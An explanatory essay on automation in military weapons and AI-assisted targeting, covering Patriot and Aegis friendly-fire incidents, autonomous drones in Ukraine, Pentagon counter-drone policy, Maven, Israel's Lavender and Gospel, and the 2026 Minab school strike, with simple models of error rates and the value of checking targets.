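Phalanx defends a single ship at ranges of a few miles. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls longer-range missiles. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, operators select the weapon and the computer works out timing and intercept points.

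Scharre's *Army of None* describes four settings for the Aegis combat system, from manual control to Auto-Special. Auto-Special is the only one in which the ship fires without a person taking a positive step for each engagement. It shoots at whatever meets the criteria the crew has entered, unless somebody intervenes. A key in the combat centre can block every launch.

The crew enters these criteria as rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. An invented example is a rule to engage any object that approaches from the northern sector at more than 600 knots and below 1,000 feet and does not give a friendly IFF reply. The sector limit excludes aircraft approaching from an airport to the south. The speed and altitude limits exclude nearly all airliners, and the IFF condition protects friendly fighters whose transponders work. How well the rule works depends on how well the crew has guessed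 what else might fly through that sector.

The US Army's Patriot works at longer range and over land. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience working on the system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode the operator can destroy the interceptor in flight. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there would be very little else to hit and where, in a nuclear war, a mistaken shot would hardly matter. Patriot operates in lower airspace, which is full of aircraft, and Hawley thinks the Army never fully understood the difference.

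Early guidance was to keep Patriot out of automatic mode. That changed once the Army upgraded it to intercept ballistic missiles, which, Hawley writes, arrive too fast for direct human control of the details. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away impressed. But The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) recounts that the estimated kill rate, initially 40 to 50 per cent, was later revised to between 5 and 10 per cent.

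A Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer kept only 24 bits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each count. After running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. Corrected software arrived the next day.

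Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks from rockets and anti-tank missiles, must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 metres a second from 150 metres away arrives in half a second, and most people need about a quarter of a second just to react to a light. Trophy's radars detect the projectile, a computer calculates whether it will hit the tank, and a launcher fires a burst of metal fragments into its path. The crew decides whether to have the system on, and perhaps whether infantry may walk beside the tank while it is on.

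### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the task of stopping ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in less than two weeks.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. British investigators, whose summary The Register reproduced, found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe query, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The investigators thought the computer would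 probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited, but the Army trained crews to engage early and trust the system.

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was out of touch with its headquarters. A human crew still launched the missile. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, told The Register that the battery had not been recording its data, so nobody could reliably reconstruct what the operators saw. He also asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The British summary's finding about broad criteria partly answers that question.

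After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley reports that on 2 April radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The officer did not know, or forgot, that in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire as soon as it became ready, and it did. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

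*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that war, two of them friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the defence secretary, nevertheless called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The Board often lacked the data to pin down exact causes of the friendly losses, but it identified three shortfalls. The IFF system performed very poorly, air defence units shared too little information about what was in the sky, and crews were running a largely automatic procedure suited to a heavy missile attack, not to a war with 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles.

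The arithmetic is worth doing. Suppose a battery wrongly shoots down a fraction e of F friendly flights and engages all M enemy missiles. Then

share of engagements that are mistakes = eF / (eF + M)

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights put the error rate, e, at about 1 in 20,000. Because there were only nine enemy missiles, even that low rate meant that two of 11 engagements were mistakes. With 200 enemy missiles and everything else unchanged, two of 202 would have been mistakes, or 1 per cent. To reach 1 per cent with only nine, the error rate would have had to be about 1 in 450,000. The same machine in the same mode can therefore be a sensible choice in one war and a poor one in another, and someone has to recognise which kind of war they are fighting.

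The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions, improving data sharing between air defence units, and fixing the IFF system, which had already shown problems in exercises. An Army briefing went further and recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, had meanwhile withdrawn the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a short-range ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask permission. Iraq launched no more missiles that needed stopping. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews in tests of upgraded software were still making errors like those of 2003.

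### Shots that people chose

A crew, not an automatic mode, made the worst mistake of this kind. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About seven minutes later the cruiser's crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

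Aegis recorded largely correct data, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors in the combat centre reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and then an aircraft descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigators attributed these errors to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting information to an attack they already expected. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

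One weakness of the system was that its large displays did not show plainly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive numbers to find out. Automatic firing would not necessarily have saved the airliner. Under a rule based on altitude trend, the system would have held fire, but under one based on heading and the lack of a friendly military reply, it might well have launched.

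The Red Sea campaign of 2023–25 was the longest test of ship defence since then. In January 2025, after about 15 months, the Navy said that its ships had fired roughly 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors, plus 160 rounds from their main guns. No Houthi missile is known to have hit an American warship. The campaign shows that crews with this equipment can defend themselves, but the Navy has not published how many of those shots a person approved individually, so it is hard to tell how much firing without such approval contributed.

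Friendly aircraft again came under fire in 2024. In February the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone and missed only because both malfunctioned. In December the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose two crew ejected. A Navy investigation judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available to the ship.

The publicly documented friendly-fire losses in the 2026 Iran war also appear to have been caused by people. On the night of 1 March, American time, three F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026), and observers at first suspected ground-based missiles. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*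 (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired all three missiles, soon after an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service has since counted the aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The investigation continues, and the command has not described the weapon or how the other aircraft's crew identified its target. Neither case supports blaming an automatic mode, but both show that automatic weapons should be compared with frightened people who have poor information and also make mistakes.

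### Why this delegation has been acceptable

Militaries have used weapons like these for more than 40 years with little public objection. The accepted ones target a narrow type of object, such as a missile diving at a ship. They cover a limited area and protect whoever is using them. Crews switch on the automatic mode for short periods, and a supervisor can switch it off.

A supervisor cannot stop a Trophy shot, which takes half a second, and a Phalanx supervisor with six seconds is only slightly better placed. Supervisors are more useful for ending the automatic mode after a first mistake, or keeping it off when conditions do not suit it. Short activation also matters because it limits the machine's authority to moments when an attack is likely. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot's automatic mode was in use during a month of very light attack.

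Limiting a weapon to a narrow target type helps only if the criteria that define the type are also narrow. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough that the system classified a bomber coming in to land as one. The proportion of friendly or civilian objects in the area seems to matter at least as much, though many lists of conditions omit it. Few such objects fly toward a warship on the open sea, but the Vincennes was under a civil air route, and the Patriots were under the return path of an air force.

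Besides the moral reason people usually give, a defensive purpose helps for a practical one. A defensive system can identify an incoming missile by its behaviour, whereas a weapon that hunts for parked lorries must rely on their appearance.

### Strike drones and jammed links

Drones that attack ground targets are also becoming autonomous, but short decision time is less of the reason. A small drone flying at 120 km/h takes 30 seconds to cover its last kilometre, while a subsonic missile covers nine kilometres in the same time. An operator with a good video link has time to look at the target.

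Operators struggle to stay connected to their drones because jamming cuts the video feed and control signal. Jamming also blocks satellite navigation. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is why Russia's V2U attack drone compares live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Until recently, both sides used machine vision at scale only for the final approach, after an operator had picked the target. A fully autonomous drone also picks the target itself. Full autonomy saves labour too, because a force can launch more drones than it has pilots.

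These military advantages are real, but they address communications and manpower problems, which have other solutions. Both armies already fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them, so jamming does not affect the link. The cable limits range and can snag, but it keeps a person in control.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniya wreckage in the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. It also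 contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The officials said the module from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so experts could read its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of target it could recognise.

The three deaths and the Russian strike are established. There is good evidence that Russia was flying Molniyas with onboard computers and no control link, because the newspaper's reporters photographed the modules in two drones that had not fully exploded. The claim that a drone of this type killed the three people depends on the Ukrainian examination, and that drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. The drone's target is partly inferred. The investigators believe that an operator sent it to the petrol station and that the software then chose a target there, most likely propane tanks. Katerina Bondar of the Center for Strategic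 and International Studies, an American think tank, considered the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. She said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

The software apparently did not choose the victims. The drone hit a wall on its way in, and the people it killed were running for shelter. A remotely piloted drone could have crashed in the same place, and an operator willing to attack a petrol station in a city had already accepted that people might die there. But this drone had no antenna, so nobody could call it off. As in the earlier example of a swarm and a scattered tank formation, it is unclear whether the operator or the drone "selected" the target. In the essay *Faster, not wiser*, the legal scholar Moffett (2026) argues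 that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, whether a person or a machine selects them.

The attack met almost none of the conditions that made Phalanx acceptable. Propane tanks are common civilian objects, the attack took place in a city, its purpose was offensive, and no one could intervene. Ukraine is also using Russian-occupied Crimea to test weapons that choose their own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those tests are publicly known.

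### Shooting down small drones

Automatic firing is spreading fastest in defence against drones, where the main argument for it is the number of drones. Suppose a base detects drones 3 km away, approaching at 50 metres a second, and wants to stop them at least 500 metres out. It has 50 seconds to stop the first one. An operator who takes 15 seconds for each approval can deal with three before the rest get through, and one who takes five seconds can deal with ten. A large enough group therefore requires a response at machine speed, even though no single drone does. Ukraine's official tally for September 2026 was more than 48,000 drones, an average of over one a minute.

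This makes partial delegation more attractive than it is against missiles. A person could approve a whole group after looking at one or two of its members, or an automatic mode could start only once the number of drones passes a limit. Small drones are slow, like the boats and helicopters for which Phalanx got its camera, so a person has time to look at a single unidentified one. Identifying it is harder, though, because a hostile quadcopter and a hobbyist's may be the same model.

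The Pentagon has also been speeding up approvals for counter-drone equipment. On 28 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that runs counter-drone work. If an approver has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days, and approvers are to issue interim permissions when testing suggests low or manageable risk.

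In a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction itself concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. Hegseth also wrote that the department would not let "self-imposed restrictions" hold up its defence against drones.

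The delays at issue are the weeks and months that paperwork takes. The department said the September memo did not change the rules for using the weapons, so the memo is not an order to let machines fire. Treating delay as a risk is reasonable, since leaving a base undefended is also dangerous. But a refusal must be signed and sent up the chain of command, while the published principles attach no similar burden to an approval that turns out badly. An official who is unsure whether a system can tell a drone from a light aircraft now has a personal reason to approve it.

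That uncertainty matters most in the United States, where the memo responds partly to a surge of unauthorised drones over military bases. Most things flying near those bases are harmless, and the ratio of friendly to hostile objects is probably far higher than the 4,000 to one that Patriot crews faced in 2003.

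## AI in choosing targets and planning strikes

A gun that defends a base against drones only has to deal with objects already flying towards it, but a military planning air strikes must first choose its targets. Software has made this work much faster. Many of the targets are buildings that have stood in one place for years, and for most of these the deadline comes from the attacker's own plan.

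### From a camera feed to a strike

The best-documented targeting system is the American Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left after its employees protested. According to Lawfare, early users saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch drone footage. In 2018 the project's director, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, began working with Palantir and others on one platform to show everything together. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months.

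Suppose a lorry carrying a missile launcher is parked at the edge of a village. In outline, the system handles it like this:

1. Data come in from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from example pictures, search the images and draw a yellow box around the lorry. An analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label.
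3. The software puts the lorry on a shared map with other information about the area, including the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
4. The lorry joins a list of nominations, or proposed targets, which the software helps to rank.
5. An algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. A person picks an option and orders the strike.
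7. The user watches the result through the same sensors and decides whether to strike again.

In the war with Iran, Maven also proposed directions of attack and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Al-Monitor (2026) describes an online demonstration in which a Pentagon official said Maven "magically" turns a threat into a workflow with such proposals.

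Much of the time saved was spent on clerical work. Cukor said in March 2026 that before these tools, analysts spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing and 97 per cent gathering data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Automating that work takes no judgment away from people. In principle, analysts could use the saved hours to examine each target more closely, but the exercises and wars described below suggest that commanders mostly use them to strike more targets.

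Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. Today's models are presumably better. Even in 2024, Maven was useful because it searched footage that nobody would otherwise have watched. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. But at 60 per cent accuracy, the analyst's correction in step 2 matters a great deal.

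Maven is formally a decision support system because a person orders the strike. But by then, software has influenced which targets and options that person sees. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which a commander may exercise real judgment over choices that a machine has already narrowed.

### What language models do in it

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came to Maven after computer vision. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to put Anthropic's AI model Claude on classified networks. According to CSIS, analysts can ask questions in ordinary language instead of building a database query, and the model can look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, help interpret an enemy's intentions, and propose courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. CSIS also describes tools that answer questions about uploaded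 documents or help officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the Maven programme and produces many of its vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was measured, and the official is not a neutral judge of the programme.

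Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon has signed agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, and has disclosed that Project Maven also uses Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

A language model can write a fluent, specific and false account that an analyst can check only by going back to the sources. Errors by vision models, such as mistaking a tractor for a launcher, are often visible in the image itself. CNN reported in September 2026 that US Special Operations Command had used AI to help write an intelligence report that wrongly claimed a Chinese ship was carrying material for Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation against the ship when further investigation exposed the error. Taking time to investigate sacrificed very little, because a ship at sea could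 still be found an hour later.

### Scarlet Dragon and DASH

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises it ran in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000.

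That is a hundredfold reduction in staff, and the gain must be large even if the comparison is generous. But an exercise has no real enemy trying to hide and no real civilians who might be near a target. Matching a cell's output also does not show that the targets were equally well chosen. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the Scarlet Dragon result supports only the claim about speed.

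The US Air Force tested a narrower task in 2025 in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, airmen and software developers spent two weeks in April building prototypes in Las Vegas, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The next two compared the performance of software with that of people.

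In DASH 2, planners received a list of targets and a fixed supply of aircraft and weapons, and had to work out how to attack. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the times and noted that some of the software's plans would not have worked. DASH 3, held that autumn, included military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from half a dozen companies. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their home base, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal, and protecting a Navy vessel adrift without power (Breaking Defense, 2026). The U.S. Air Force then checked the plans for errors, and the quality figures for DASH 3 are its own.

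| Experiment | Planner | Time | Plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | People | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | about the same as the software |
| DASH 2 | Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3 | People | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| DASH 3 | Software | under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool |

The speed gain is clear, with the software producing plans 400 times as fast in DASH 2. The quality figures are harder to compare, because the 97 per cent is the score of the best of about six tools, while the 48 per cent is for the people as a group. Choosing the best tool after the results are in overstates the software's advantage, though probably not by enough to explain so wide a gap. The improvement between the two experiments is also consistent with the Pentagon's statement in its account of DASH 2 that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have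 raised its score from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, 90 of each 300 would be invalid, and no commander could read enough of them to find out which. Without a good way to rank and check the plans, the software only moves the delay from writing plans to choosing one.

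The DASH problems suit computers because a program can check a plan's fuel, distances, timing and routes. DASH 2 supplied the targets, so it did not test whether a building marked as a barracks was one, and a workable plan could still send a missile to the wrong place. Judging by the published scoring, DASH 3 did not test target identification either.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel used AI to find targets on a large scale before the United States did. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to an enemy and recommends them to an analyst. Lavender lists people whom it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fire Factory assigns approved targets to aircraft, calculates the munitions needed and proposes a schedule, which reportedly cut the time needed to assemble an attack from hours to minutes.

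Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, when analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. By another account, it produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that 11-day war. That would be about 18 a day, still far more than before. The air force had run out of targets in Gaza in 2014 and again in 2021, so the software relieved a shortage of targets. In early November 2023 the Israeli military said that its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets. By mid-December the military had struck more than 22,000, though how many came from the Gospel is unknown.

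Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call that Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The military approved its wide use after a sample of the list proved 90 per cent accurate. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the men were wrongly listed. The officers also said that commanders allowed the deaths of 5 to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that the air force often struck such men at home with unguided bombs.

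The Israeli military denies much of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, says analysts must examine each target independently, and denies having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The officers are anonymous, but their testimony is detailed and several agree on the main points. Even by their account, people set the accepted number of civilian deaths, chose the bombs and decided how long to review each target. Lavender supplied names fast enough for those choices to apply to thousands of men.

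One officer defended the practice as a way to save time, saying that for a junior militant "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence". But a junior militant asleep at home doesn't require a decision within seconds, as a missile nine seconds from a ship does. The reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each name could have spent 20 minutes, which would have meant fewer strikes per day.

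The Gospel's training data also lacked examples of things that only look like targets. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that analysts had discarded the records of sites they examined and rejected. A program trained that way has little chance to learn the difference between a barracks and the school next door. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed the problem.

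### A thousand strikes in a day

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. It had at least 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS estimates was ten times what the United States could have managed before Maven. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The widely cited 86 seconds per decision assumes that one team reviews every target in turn. In general,

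review time per target = (reviewing teams × hours each team works) / number of targets

Twenty teams working for 24 hours would have had 29 minutes for each target. But American planners had started identifying targets before the war, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, an account of a Bloomberg investigation. If 20 teams had worked on the list for 12 hours a day in the two weeks before the first strike, they would have had about 3.4 hours for each target.

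The Pentagon has not published the number of teams, so 20 is an assumption. The formula also assumes that work can run in parallel. If a single commander had to approve every strike personally on the day, each approval would have taken 86 seconds or less on average, however many analysts had worked on the file. The figure may therefore describe the time for one approval, but it does not measure how long anyone spent checking whether a target was what the file claimed.

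Accounts from people who took part are better evidence of haste. In earlier wars, staff could take hours to propose targets and assess whether each one fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which draws on the same investigation.

Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed to the target list. The Decoder reported that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS wrote more cautiously that the military used Maven to help strike them, which could mean anything from proposing a site to summarising its file. Admiral Brad Cooper, by then the head of Central Command, said the tools helped staff process vast amounts of information while people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

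### The school in Minab

One of those first-day strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Saturday, a school day, and AP (2026) reports that staff phoned parents to collect their children after learning that bombs had begun falling on Tehran. One father collected his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. He had offered two young relatives a lift home, but they told him that their own father was coming.

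Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name. They include 123 children, none older than 13, and 26 members of staff. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. Some Iranian state media reports have given higher figures.

The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that once belonged to it. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school's separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that it had a play area by 2017. The US military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a different system that was not connected to that database.

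Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former American officials about the Pentagon's inquiry, and NDTV gives a full account of its findings. The order for an overwhelming assault in the last days of February left little time to finalise the targets. Officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school, although commercial images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut about 90 per cent of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, and the rules did not require them to.

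The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff passed over them for "expediency". If that is right, the software did flag the problem, at least in general terms, and staff overrode it to save time.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* disputed early reports that AI had picked the school, quoting sources who blamed human error. Later reporting did not overturn that account, but officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with the wrong label and came out as one of the recommended first-day targets. They also said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not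 responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

The original mistake was an old label that nobody corrected. There is good but anonymous evidence that Maven carried the mistake forward and that some of its users trusted it to do a check it was not doing. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. Nor has anyone publicly shown that a vision model misread the building or that a language model played a part.

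The inquiry's report might settle some of this. According to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, an independent investigator gave findings to Central Command in April, and the command then wanted to examine failures going back years. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

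Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence for the strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

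### What waiting costs

The Minab strike is hard to reconcile with the view that speed excuses targeting errors. The school posed no imminent threat, and if it had been a naval building, it would still have been there a day later.

The best argument for speed in such a campaign is surprise. According to NDTV, planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz were high on the list. Boats and officers leave the targeted buildings once the first bombs fall. Hitting air defences early also protects the pilots who come later. These are serious military reasons for speed, which can save lives on the attacker's side.

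Those are reasons to strike quickly, but choosing targets is a separate job that can be finished before the first missile is launched. If looking at a fresh image and searching other databases took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts. The United States chose the date of this war. Laurie Blank, who advised the Pentagon's general counsel from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as fighting under attack, especially in an operation launched by choice.

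If political leaders will not move the date of an attack, planners can still shorten the target list. Leaving every unverified site off the first day's strikes would have meant hitting fewer targets. In Minab, it would have removed one supposed naval building from a list of more than 1,000 targets, which seems unlikely to have changed the war.

Fleeting targets are harder. A mobile launcher may drive off while an analyst is still looking at it. Suppose that such targets stay put for an average time L, and that a check takes time t. The chance of losing the target during the check is roughly 1 − e^(−t/L). Let q be the chance that the nomination is wrong, c the share of wrong nominations that the check catches, H the harm of striking a wrong target, and V the value of hitting a right one. The check is worth making if

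q × c × H > (1 − q) × (1 − e^(−t/L)) × V

In an invented example, launchers stay for 30 minutes on average, 5 per cent of nominations are wrong, and a five-minute check catches half of the errors. The check loses 15 per cent of the real launchers, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does at least about six times as much harm as a right one does good. The commander should probably fire in open desert, where a mistake wastes a missile, but should check first if the target is beside a block of flats. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, the good done by a right strike (V) includes saving the people the launcher would kill, and the case becomes similar to that of the ship under attack.

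For a fixed building, L is measured in years, so the right-hand side is almost zero. A half-hour check is then worth making to avoid almost any harm, unless the delay loses something else, such as surprise.

Software that gathers evidence faster could help without removing the person from the decision. If a tool let the analyst do the same check in one minute instead of five, about 3 per cent of the launchers would escape during the check. By the formula, the check would then be worthwhile once a mistake did about 1.2 times as much harm as a success did good.

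One early use of Maven was in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports the account of Barakat, a father of five, who says that he and two friends were in the vehicle, driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

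A commander with soldiers on the ground cannot wait long to find out who is in an unexplained vehicle. The software may have correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine why the vehicle was there. The commander then had to make a new decision under pressure, with very little information.

Shabibi examined strikes in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. The number of strikes the algorithms helped with is still secret, so the rise may have come from other changes in the campaign and is only weak evidence that Maven did damage. Advocates of AI targeting often argue that better detection will mean fewer civilian deaths, but the findings from Somalia count against the idea that adding AI is enough to reduce civilian harm.

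### Using AI to question targets

The same software could be used to look for reasons not to strike. An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a red team, a group that plays the opponent to find weaknesses. It would test every nominated target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while the targeting process runs. It could bring up precedents, flag allies' concerns, or help a commander understand an estimate of civilian deaths. The article acknowledges problems, including automation bias and reasoning that nobody can follow afterwards.

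After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. That early result is encouraging, but the numbers of flags, false alarms and misses are not public.

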